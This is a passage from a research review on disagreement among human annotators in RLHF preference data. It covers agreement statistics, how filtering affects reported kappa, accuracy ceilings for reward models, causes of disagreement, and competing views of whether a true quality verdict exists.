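The rows are only loosely comparable. Weighted kappa reflects strength of preference as well as direction, so it doesn't convert into a percentage. The share of diverging pairs also depends on how many annotators judge each pair. If each annotator sides with the majority view 80 percent of the time, at least one of three will dissent on 48 percent of pairs, and at least one of four on 59 percent.

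Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked to judge. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.00 percent of the time on helpfulness alone and 66.53 percent on safety alone, but 61.65 percent when they gave a single verdict covering both.

### From 22–0 to 11–11

Average agreement can hide large differences between pairs. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) picks out two pairs of the Reddit summaries that 22 people had judged. In one pair, both summaries are about whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip across the United States, and the vote was 11 to 11. In the other, the writer is dating a married man who is separated but still lives with his wife, and her friends don't support her. One summary explains this clearly and the other garbles it, and all 22 people chose the clear one.

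If a reward model preferred the garbled summary, it would be making about as clear a mistake as a vote can establish. Neither choice on the road-trip pair would count against it. But if only one person had judged each pair, the two pairs would look the same in the data because each would have one winner and one loser.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found a similar spread when 25 people judged each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts. Nearly everyone agreed on some pairs, while on others the judgments were spread almost evenly across the options. Reward models' scores tracked the human ratings less closely where people disagreed more. The study attributes this to training on clearer cases, but some drop is to be expected regardless of training, because the average preference on a divided pair is small and depends more on who happened to vote.

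Gooding and Mansoor also tested which levels of annotator agreement make the best training data. They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a deliberate spread of levels, and a random sample. The model trained on the spread was the most accurate on about 1,270 held-out comparisons, and the low-agreement model was by far the least accurate. But the high-agreement model's scores correlated best with experts' ratings of factual consistency (0.75, against 0.35 for the spread model), while the spread model's scores correlated best with their ratings of coherence (0.54 against 0.35) and of the choice of important content (0.74 against 0.51).

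The proposed explanation is that people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, so a model trained only on those pairs can rely on superficial signs of quality. This is plausible, but the study covers only summarisation, and its random sample had nearly the same mix of agreement levels as the sample deliberately chosen to span them. The evidence is stronger that evenly split pairs make poor training data on their own, because the choice of a single winner for an 11–11 pair is close to random.

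### What researchers remove before counting

The HelpSteer series shows how far filtering can raise a published agreement figure without any change in the annotators' ratings. For HelpSteer2-Preference, the raw weighted kappa was 0.489. Wang and colleagues applied the same three-closest-ratings filter as in HelpSteer3-Preference, which removed 10 percent of pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. Removing another 22 percent of pairs, whose ratings averaged about zero, raised it to 0.878.

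This process can turn a split vote into a unanimous one. In the exercise example, three of five annotators preferred the short answer, B. Suppose those three rated the pair 1, 2 and 2 in B's favour, while the other two rated it −2. The three closest ratings all favour B, so the two that favour A are dropped and the pair passes the filter with what looks like near-perfect agreement. The kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference reflects this selection, although Wang and colleagues also credit strict recruitment and quality control.

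Only part of the gain in such figures comes from selection. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 while the team clarified the guidelines, added reviews and removed annotators it considered unreliable, and then to 0.791 after a final filter. By the end, the team and its contractor had excluded about half of all annotations. Some of those were surely careless, but the team acknowledges that others may have reflected real differences in preference, and kappa doesn't measure how many were of each kind.

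Studies also often leave out ties. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that 26.32 percent of verdicts in MultiPref, where annotators could call two answers equal, were ties, and it ignored them in training and testing. Anthropic left out ties and the weakest preferences, and the summarisation researchers excluded indifferent verdicts when they calculated agreement. HelpSteer2-Preference gave annotators no way to call two valid answers equal, because Wang and colleagues wanted people to commit to a choice and look harder at small differences. Forcing a choice can do that, but someone who still sees no difference has to pick one, and the data then record indifference as a preference. Dropping ties tends to raise measured agreement, and forcing a choice tends to lower it. In both cases, the reader can't see that some people found no difference between the answers, which matters when the claim is that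 one answer is worse.

People may be less consistent about slight preferences than strong ones. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rejudged some pairs after three days. They chose the same answer 73.9 percent of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better. There were only 75 repeated comparisons, so the gap could be due to chance. The researchers then tested reward models only on the strong preferences. Even if the gap is real, a test without slight preferences measures performance on the easier part of the problem.

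The case for filtering training data is mixed. Wang and colleagues reason that a reward model shouldn't learn from pairs whose true preference nobody can estimate with confidence. But *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that filtering generally hurt accuracy, because labels given with low confidence still helped, though less than the others. Whether or not filtering helps training, readers who want to know how often people agree need the agreement rate from before filtering.

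### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Disagreement also limits how well any reward model can score on a test, because the test labels come from the same divided annotators. Suppose that each pair has a majority view, meaning the answer that most annotators would choose, and that each annotator matches it with probability q, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both match the majority view or both miss it, so their rate of agreement is

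a = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

With 63 percent agreement, q = (1 + √0.26)/2, or about 0.76. A reward model that always picked the majority view would therefore match a single annotator's label on only 76 percent of pairs, and the other 24 percent would be counted as errors.

A reward model might be marked wrong on a third of pairs, roughly the error rate of those in Pathmanathan and Huang's study. If its disagreements with the majority are unrelated to the annotators', that error rate means it agrees with the majority on about 83 percent of pairs. Of the 33 misses in every 100 pairs, about 20 are pairs where only the model agrees with the majority, and about 13 are pairs where only the annotator does. On another 4 pairs, both disagree with the majority, so the test marks the model correct. The model therefore disagrees with most people on about 17 pairs,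 half the number it was marked wrong on.

The calculation assumes that there are no ties, that one annotator labels each test pair, and that 63 percent is the agreement rate within the group that supplied the labels. Anthropic's figure compares two groups, so the calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for its dataset. The calculation also assumes that q is the same for every pair, but the 22–0 and 11–11 votes show that it varies.

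At the opposite extreme, everyone agrees on 26 percent of pairs and the rest are coin tosses. Two annotators would again agree 63 percent of the time (26 plus half of 74), but now the best model could match only 63 percent of labels. Any other mixture puts the ceiling between 63 and 76 percent.

On the Reddit summaries, single annotators agreed with the researchers 72 percent of the time, and the majority of three did so 77 percent of the time. If q were the same for every pair, the majority's figure would be 78 percent. If every pair were either unanimous or a coin toss, the majority would agree no more often than a single annotator. The data are closer to the first case, so the ceiling for that dataset was probably near the upper end, around 83 percent. This estimate is rough because it depends on a few percentage points with sizeable margins of error.

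The agreement rate is the ceiling on a system's accuracy only in the coin-toss extreme, but it is often treated as the ceiling in general. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* takes its experts' 71.4 percent agreement as a practical upper bound, and concludes that most of the remaining error of its 65.68 percent accurate system comes from ambiguous pairs. With a constant q, the ceiling would be about 83 percent against one expert's label and 92 percent against a vote of three, so much of the error would come from the system rather than from ambiguous pairs.

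A reward model whose accuracy matches the agreement rate between annotators predicts an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator would. InstructGPT's reward models did this, with 72.4 percent accuracy against 72.6 percent agreement. A model can exceed the agreement rate because it learns from many people and can average out their quirks. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), an LLM judge's scores agreed with the average human score at an alpha of 0.583, while individual people agreed with the average of the others at 0.320.

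Reward models can remain fairly accurate even when many of their training labels are wrong. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed 30 percent of the labels in four datasets at random, and their reward models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their best accuracy. The models mostly became less confident instead of switching to the wrong answer. Random reversals are a mild test, however, because they lack the consistent bias towards one kind of answer that annotators with a shared taste would have.

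More votes per test pair raise the ceiling. With q at 0.76, the majority of three annotators matches the wider majority view on about 85 percent of pairs, and the majority of five on about 90 percent. This matters for searches like that of He and colleagues, which starts from pairs on which a reward model contradicts a recorded human preference. If each preference came from one annotator, about 20 of the 33 contradictions in the example would be pairs on which most people side with the model. Collecting five new votes on each of the 33 pairs would identify most of those false finds. For a pair like the two road-trip summaries, though, more votes would only confirm that neither answer has a majority.

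## Why do people disagree, and how much of it is error?

If three of five annotators prefer the short answer about exercise and two prefer the long one, we can't tell why they disagree from the count. The question may have two readings, since a student writing an essay would want the long answer, while someone wondering whether to take up running would want the short one. The annotators may read the question the same way but have different tastes. They may understand the task differently, so one looks for the answer with more information and another for the one that is easier to use. Or someone may have misread an answer, clicked the wrong button, or had no preference and chosen only because the form required a choice.

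Slips and empty votes are good reasons to discount a verdict, but differences in taste or reading are not.

### What divides annotators on ordinary requests

In *Diverging Preferences*, the source of the counts of divided pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also looked for possible causes of the disagreement. They sorted these causes into ten categories in four classes. The table gives the share of diverging pairs in which they saw each cause.

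| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt leaves the task unclear | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
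| Errors | Mistakes, inventions or broken output in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In most of the examples, it is easy to see why people disagreed. One prompt asks the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. In one answer it introduces itself as a server, and in the other it shows a command line and waits for input. Another prompt asks whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace, and one answer is 356 words long while the other is 53. A third asks for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", and both answers are nonsense verse.

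Zhang and colleagues developed the categories using 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, counting only identical sets of causes as agreement. A version of Krippendorff's alpha that gives partial credit for overlapping sets was 0.68 and 0.62. These values are respectable for such a loosely defined task, but even the people who wrote the categories often disagreed about which causes applied to a pair.

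The columns add up to 161 and 162 percent because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. The exercise pair would count under both verbosity and format. Refusals seem to count twice routinely, once for the reason and once for the form.

This overlap matters for the study's main claim, that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator error. The evidence is that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an unclear prompt influence more than 75 percent of disagreements. But a pair of answers can differ in length and also contain a mistake that one annotator missed, so the high figure for these factors doesn't imply that error is rare.

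A larger difficulty is that the "errors" class covers mistakes in the answers, not mistakes by the annotators. In one example, the user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, and an answer offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who prefers that answer has probably missed the mistake, but someone else might notice such a mistake and think it minor. Zhang and colleagues mention both possibilities, but the category doesn't separate them. The taxonomy also has no category for an annotator who skims or misclicks, so if the two answers differ in length, a careless vote will look like a disagreement about length.

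The coding also covers only pairs on which annotators disagreed. Answers differ in length on many pairs where everyone agrees, so it is hard to know how much of the 38 or 44 percent reflects a cause of disagreement and how much is coincidence. The study does establish that most disputed pairs have some feature over which sensible people could differ, but only the annotators could have said whether that feature decided their votes.

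### One word, several criteria

Annotators often have to judge which answer is more helpful. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Suppose a user has just lost a job, and one answer offers sympathy while the other lists places to look for work. Two annotators with the same tastes could still disagree if one thinks the task is to judge comfort and the other usefulness. Asking them again wouldn't expose the misunderstanding, because each would apply the same meaning.

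Defining the criterion more tightly can reduce disagreement, but it can also lead annotators to agree on the wrong thing. Kraus and Kroll recount how a UCLA research team sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The team's definitions produced high agreement between coders, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action crime series, which few viewers would accept.

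Kraus and Kroll place annotation tasks on a scale. Counting the words in a document is at one end, where disagreement is noise that researchers should remove. Identifying sexist or political language is at the other, where people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and disagreement carries information worth keeping. They add that every task has some noise. Comparing two chatbot answers is hard to place on the scale because a single verdict often combines both kinds of judgment. An annotator may have to decide whether a date is correct, whether the tone is right, and which of the two matters more.

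### Groups and individuals

Some disagreement follows differences in background, religion or age, as we would expect if it reflects values. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed the DICES dataset, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Between 60 and 104 annotators judged each of 1,340 conversations. In one conversation, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies "Great!" and promises to wait. Of 104 annotators, all in the United States, 61 called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. Nine of the 25 White annotators called it unsafe, compared with 16 of the 23 Black annotators. Homan and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so the size of the gap isn't typical. But the history of lynching plainly lies behind the gap, and clearer instructions would do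 little to close it.

Before the analysis, they removed 31 annotators as unreliable. The warning signs were working unusually fast or slowly, repeating the same response, and disagreeing with others unusually often. They checked the suspicious cases by hand, which was wise, since someone with an uncommon point of view would also be expected to disagree often.

Group differences also appear when people choose between answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models and scored the answers. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama-7b ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of this movement is chance, because the leading models also changed order across random samples of 100 participants. But differences between people remained when Kirk and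 colleagues compared near-identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious participants had asked. Even the most popular model in the American sample was a participant's first choice among four at most 45 percent of the time.

Nationality is a poor predictor of which answers people prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday prompts. The researchers selected some of the answers to express opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reason. Preferences varied widely within every country.

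Ordinary preference data would miss much of this variation. When the same researchers had 21 language models answer the prompts in the usual way, only about 15 percent of sets of four answers included one that expressed traditional values. If a bereaved user asks for comfort and both answers are secular, a religious annotator and an irreligious one have no chance to disagree about faith. Annotators with different values may therefore disagree little on a pair because its answers are alike.

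*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful figures on how much of the variation in ratings group membership explains, because the same 100 people scored all 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3 percent of the variation, or 6.9 percent when the analysis allowed traits to act in combination. Features of the prompts explained 27.3 percent.

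Those percentages understate the role of traits in disagreement, because the total includes differences between prompts. Everyone rates a question about the weather as less harmful than one about child trafficking, and that isn't disagreement. If a share v of the variation lies between prompts, then traits explain

R² / (1 − v)

of the variation between people who rated the same prompt. The prompt features put v at 0.273 or more, which raises 6.9 percent to about 9. If v were 0.5, the result would be about 14 percent. Even then, more than four fifths of the disagreement would have some other source.

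Other studies also suggest that annotators' social groups explain little of the variation in their judgments. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92 percent of the variance in labels for sexist tweets to differences between the tweets, which leaves 8 percent for demographics and unexplained error together. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), information about annotators' social groups did not significantly improve a model's predictions of how individuals would label toxic comments. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had ten people judge which action was better in each scenario and found that groups endorsed particular traits at similar rates. Groups with similar averages can still reach opposite verdicts on a single scenario, as the lynching example shows, but large general differences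 between groups would probably have shown up.

Disagreement that group membership doesn't explain is a mixture of lasting individual differences and noise. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that individual habits last. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their decisions. A classifier identified the annotator from a single label and explanation 57 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by guessing. Its accuracy rose to 96 percent when it used the average of 50 labels and explanations. The annotators differed in their verdicts, with one choosing "neutral" more often than the rest. But the classifier could also use their writing style, such as long explanations or frequent use of "might" and "could", so its success is only partly evidence of stable judgment.

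### Votes that may express no preference

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether some votes express a preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion about, and that many give an unrelated answer when asked again months later. Annotators are under similar pressure to answer, since a form left blank doesn't count as completed work.

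The paper distinguishes four types of response:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view and responds because the task demands it.
- A constructed preference is a view that someone forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so a different wording might have produced a different view.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, for example when an annotator misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the answer.
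- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's own values or tastes, though it may not be fully settled.

Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, improve the questions that lead people to construct preferences, fix the task where it produces artifacts, and train on genuine preferences. They concede that there are no sharp boundaries between these types, and that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer probably record stable preferences.

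Their first test uses PRISM, where they found 44 cases in which one participant scored the same model's identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another was asking whether Kanye West is a good role model, and gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer that a reader could see as balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt.

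The 57 percent figure covers only the 44 cases with inconsistent scores, so it does not show how many votes in general are empty. The researchers also labeled the cases based on their own view of the content. They attributed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges to non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to prefer one reply to a greeting over another.

PRISM's design suggests another explanation for some cases. From the second turn of a conversation onward, participants saw two answers sampled from the same model, and short replies will sometimes have been identical. A participant who saw "You're welcome!" twice may have moved one slider just to pick a winner. That preference would be an odd thing to train on, but it wouldn't reflect a change of mind over time.

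The paper reports that 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs in PRISM, or 20 percent, received scores at least 15 points apart from the same person. It also reports that the median participant was inconsistent on 56 percent of similar pairs. The 56 percent figure seems to come from a pool of about 44,000 pairs that the researchers matched by prompt. Most of those pairs must be different answers to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

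The second test uses seven pairs of similar prompts from PluriHarms. One researcher judged three of the pairs to be equivalent and decided which prompt was more harmful in the other four. On the equivalent pairs, 16.7 percent of the time an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. On the other four, 7.9 percent of the time an annotator rated the less harmful prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. One annotator gave ratings of 100 and 0 to a pair of requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

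The equivalent pairs also help show whether inconsistent annotators lack a preference or are only judging a hard item. Five percent of annotators rated two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives more than 30 points apart. For two questions about how security researchers take apart software to find its weaknesses, 22 percent did. If a fixed group of careless people were to blame, the rates should have been closer. The two software questions had almost the same average rating, 48.2 and 49.3, so people moved in both directions around a middling score, which looks like uncertainty about a borderline case. The reactor pair is weaker evidence, because the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7 between the two wordings. "Ignoring alarms" may sound like sabotage and "maximize reactor power output" like engineering, in which case annotators were responding to a difference in apparent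 meaning.

Being torn over a hard case is different from having no view. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But they object to treating that person like someone who is guessing or whose choice depends on which answer appears first.

### What happens when the inconsistent annotators go

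The paper's most quoted result concerns what inconsistency does to majority verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms annotator an inconsistency ratio:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within a theme / expected variance in random sets of that person's ratings

A theme is a topic such as self-harm or privacy. A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do overall. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. According to the paper, removing the inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts.

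The ratio compares ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of one prompt, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that nearly a fifth of majority labels depend on unreliable people. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that ranged from benign to dangerous. Suppose one annotator rates a question about preventing self-harm at 10 and a request for methods at 90, while another rates both at 90. The annotator who distinguishes between them has the higher variance within the theme and may be classed as inconsistent. This would also help explain why the "consistent" annotators were harsher, since rating everything on an alarming theme as harmful keeps the variance low.

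The size of the effect is uncertain too. The appendix describes simulated panels of five annotators, a realistic number to hire. The majority flipped on 17 of the 150 prompts when panels were drawn from the more consistent half of annotators instead of from everyone, and on 11 when they were drawn from the less consistent half. Together that is 28 flips, or 18.7 percent, so the headline figure may combine the two counts. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators would account for only 17 flips, or 11.3 percent. Some prompts near the threshold would also flip if panels were drawn from a random half of the annotators, and the paper doesn't report how many.

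The result still shows that the choice of annotators can change a majority verdict on borderline prompts, which is a problem for any search that relies on small panels. It doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Asking the same person twice

A more direct test is to show people the same pair again. Suppose that 60 percent of votes on a pair go to B. Perhaps 60 percent of people always choose B and the rest always choose A. Or perhaps everyone wavers and picks B 60 percent of the time. Two different annotators would agree equally often in both cases:

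0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

When asked again, people with fixed tastes would all repeat their choice, but people who waver would do so only 52 percent of the time. Self-consistency, the rate at which one annotator gives the same verdict twice, can therefore distinguish fixed differences in taste from wavering, even when both produce the same vote split.

The three-day repeat in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was a small test of this kind. Its ten participants judged answers to their own past queries, some written with access to their personal details, and couldn't see their earlier choices the second time. They kept the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons (68 percent, with a margin of at least 11 points either way), and strong preferences seemed to last better than slight ones. Not every change was a reversal, because people could answer "about the same" the second time.

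Even so, 68 percent is low for self-agreement, because it falls in the middle of the range for two different annotators. Someone who picks the answer they lean towards 80 percent of the time will repeat their choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of cases, and two people with exactly the same leanings would agree equally often. If this rate held for ordinary preference data, individual inconsistency would account for much of the disagreement that researchers attribute to diverse preferences. Ten people judging answers about themselves can't establish that, but the result does show that a low agreement rate is not in itself evidence of different values.

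Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used preference datasets rarely have the same person judge an answer twice. They estimate that repeating 5 percent of items to check whether annotators are consistent would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget.

Asking people for their reasons is a less reliable check. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and then explain each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. In 91 percent of these 200 trials, the participant didn't notice the switch, or at least didn't object. One participant had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

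The experiment makes the short justifications that annotators write for many datasets weaker evidence of why they voted as they did. It doesn't prove that the original choices were meaningless. The page showed only one answer, so people had nothing to compare it with, and some wrote explanations that fitted their real choice. They might well have made the same choice again if they had seen both answers.

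### Separating error from real difference

Most existing data contain one vote per person on each item, so any separation of error from real difference has to rely on patterns across items. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, present a statistical model that does this with the help of information about annotators' backgrounds. Older methods assume that each item has one true label and treat departures from it as mistakes. NUTMEG instead allows one true label for each group of annotators. The probability that annotator j, from group k, gives item i the label a is

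P(a) = θⱼ · [a = Tᵢₖ] + (1 − θⱼ) · ξⱼ(a)

Here Tᵢₖ is the group's true label for the item, and the square brackets equal 1 if a matches it and 0 if not. The competence θⱼ is the probability that the annotator answers in earnest, and ξⱼ describes what they tend to choose otherwise, which Ivey and colleagues call "spam". With two possible labels, someone with a competence of 0.8 who guesses evenly the rest of the time will give their group's label in 90 percent of cases. The method estimates all these quantities together by finding the values that best fit the recorded votes. Repeated departures from the majority by a group's members on the same items are treated as a real difference, while one person's departures from their own group on scattered items lower the estimate of that person's competence.

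Ivey and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels per item. Its estimates of annotator competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older method that assumes a single truth. When the minority made up 30 percent of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its view with 92 percent accuracy, but at 10 percent even fifteen were too few. The simulation favored the method because the simulated annotators behaved exactly as its model assumes.

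On real labels, models trained on NUTMEG's output predicted each group's spread of politeness judgments better than models trained on majority votes or on the raw labels, but for offensiveness there was no significant difference. Ivey and colleagues read through the offensiveness examples and found plenty of subjective disagreement, such as whether an encouraging remark with a swear word in it is offensive, but it didn't seem to depend on which group the annotators belonged to.

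NUTMEG's main limitation for preference data is that it needs to know each annotator's group and assumes that everyone in a group who answers in earnest gives the same label. In PluriHarms, traits explained only a small part of the disagreement, so most lasting differences of taste would fall within groups, where NUTMEG treats them as spam. If all five annotators of the exercise pair belonged to the same group, NUTMEG would probably infer that the group truly prefers the short answer. It would then lower its competence estimates for the two people who like a fuller answer each time they chose one.

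## Is there a fact about quality when people disagree?

NUTMEG would probably rate the two annotators who chose the long answer about exercise as less reliable, which is fair only if they were wrong about something. Rejecting an answer that merely repeats the prompt requires no theory of quality, but when annotators disagree, what counts as an "exploit" depends on what quality is. Some researchers hold that every pair of answers has one true verdict, and others that the disagreement is itself the fact to record. A third view is that an answer can only be better for particular people, and a fourth is that someone has to set the standard and take responsibility for it.

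### One true verdict, reported with errors

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) apply the first view to patient records, where several doctors may record different answers to the same question. They assume that each patient has one true answer and each doctor has characteristic error rates, and show how to estimate those rates without knowing the true answers. The calculation starts from provisional answers, such as the majority's, and counts how often each doctor departs from them. It then recomputes the answers, giving more weight to doctors who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

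*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which a two-to-one majority is probably wrong. To apply its numbers to a check for factual mistakes, suppose that 20 percent of answers contain a mistake and three annotators check one answer.

| Annotator | Reports a mistake when there is one | Reports a mistake when there is none | Verdict on this answer |
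|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | Mistake |
| Second | 65% | 30% | Mistake |
| Third | 90% | 20% | No mistake |

Multiplying the probabilities for each possibility gives

mistake: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

no mistake: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability of a mistake is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11 percent. The probability is low because mistakes are rare and the two annotators who reported one raise many false alarms. Even if half of all answers contained a mistake, the probability would be only 34 percent.

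The best evidence for this view is that there can be a clear right answer even when agreement is low. Passonneau and Carpenter asked up to 25 people which dictionary sense a word had in each sentence. For most sentences, their model of the labels identified one sense with high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly.

On this view, someone who reports the long exercise answer, A, as an exploit is claiming that the short answer, B, is better and that A's two supporters made a mistake. Three votes to two is weak evidence of that. If all five annotators are equally accurate, two votes on each side cancel out, leaving only as much evidence as a single vote. At the 76 percent accuracy from the earlier illustration, there is a 24 percent chance that A is the better answer.

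The main objection concerns pairs like the two road-trip summaries, which split 22 people 11 to 11. If each annotator were 76 percent accurate on every pair, an even split among 22 would occur about once in 190 pairs. A defender can reply that this pair is unusually hard and that accuracy on it is close to 50 percent. But then the supposed true verdict would have no observable effect on the votes, and collecting more of them would not show which summary is better.

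A more modest reply is that most comparisons include some questions with one right answer, such as whether a date is correct, and that Dawid and Skene's model suits those. For other questions, one could define the true verdict as what people would say if they read carefully and knew all the relevant facts. That would remove mistakes, but people who ask the same question for different purposes might still want different answers.

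### Disagreement as the fact to record

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, reject the search for a single label. They argue that outside mathematics, truth is relative and "most closely related to agreement and consensus". They propose "crowd truth" instead, which uses many people's verdicts on the same item to represent the range of reasonable interpretations. On this view, a 22–0 vote and an 11–11 vote are equally good records of how much people agree about a pair of answers.

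Barbara Plank named this kind of disagreement "human label variation" in 2022. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, describe how researchers first discarded it as noise and later used it as a signal to improve their models. They call on researchers to preserve it as an end in itself (a "Selbstzweck") because it reflects the diversity of human values. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025, go further and say that the usual idea of "ground truth" rests on a "positivistic fallacy".

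An exploit report then becomes a claim that a forecast was wrong. The scores in the exercise example imply a forecast that 88 percent of annotators would choose A, and two of five did. If the forecast were right, two or fewer of five annotators would choose A only about 1.4 percent of the time. The five votes are therefore fairly strong evidence against the forecast, even though they leave real doubt about which answer is better. This holds only if researchers picked the pair in advance and didn't select it from thousands because of its votes. The forecast would also be wrong if 60 percent of people preferred A, so a wrong forecast doesn't make A a bad answer.

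Annotators' votes reflect slips and guesses as well as real disagreement. Xu, Santosh and Plank argue that researchers should separate errors from real disagreement, and count a label as an error only if the annotator gave it for an invalid reason, such as carelessness. They concede that this is still hard in practice.

The reply also partly supports the first view. If an annotator prefers an answer because they missed a factual mistake in it, we can call that reason invalid only if we accept that the answer was in fact mistaken.

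Another objection is that a developer who retrains a reward model often wants one verdict per pair. Xu, Santosh and Plank point to courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority vote and publish the dissenting opinions with it. Researchers could report finds the same way, giving the majority verdict along with the vote and the minority's reasons.

### When both verdicts are reasonable

So far, each annotator has had one verdict to report. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) describes two situations in which a careful person might accept more than one. An ambiguous task allows different interpretations. Asked whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory, an American may think of fans of the Green Bay Packers football team and say no, while a Dutch person may think of a wartime slur and say yes. A vague task leaves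 the boundary between verdicts unclear. The exercise comparison has both problems, since the prompt doesn't identify who is asking and "more helpful" doesn't specify how much extra length is too much.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term "rating indeterminacy" to mean that more than one verdict on an item is reasonable under the instructions. Most annotation forms conceal this by forcing annotators to choose one verdict. The alternative is to collect a response set, in which annotators mark every verdict they find reasonable.

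Suppose annotators have to say whether A is worse or better than B. Forty percent find only "worse" reasonable, 20 percent find only "better" reasonable, and 40 percent would accept either. If annotators can choose only one, the last group has to pick between two answers it finds reasonable. The table shows the resulting votes for "worse" under two assumptions about how that group picks.

| Verdicts the annotator finds reasonable | Share of annotators | Votes for "worse" if 80% of the undecided pick it | Votes for "worse" if 20% of the undecided pick it |
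|---|---|---|---|
| Only "worse" | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Only "better" | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 40% | 32% | 8% |
| Total | 100% | 72% | 48% |

The same opinions produce a clear majority against A in one case and a narrow majority for it in the other. A small difference in the form, such as a note asking people to prefer concise answers when in doubt, could change how they break the tie.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), Guerdan and colleagues break the observed votes into three parts:

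O = F(Eθ*)

θ* gives the share of annotators who would hold each response set after careful thought. E contains the probabilities that a lapse of attention turns one response set into another, and F contains the probabilities that someone picks a given verdict from the set they hold. O is the final split of forced votes.

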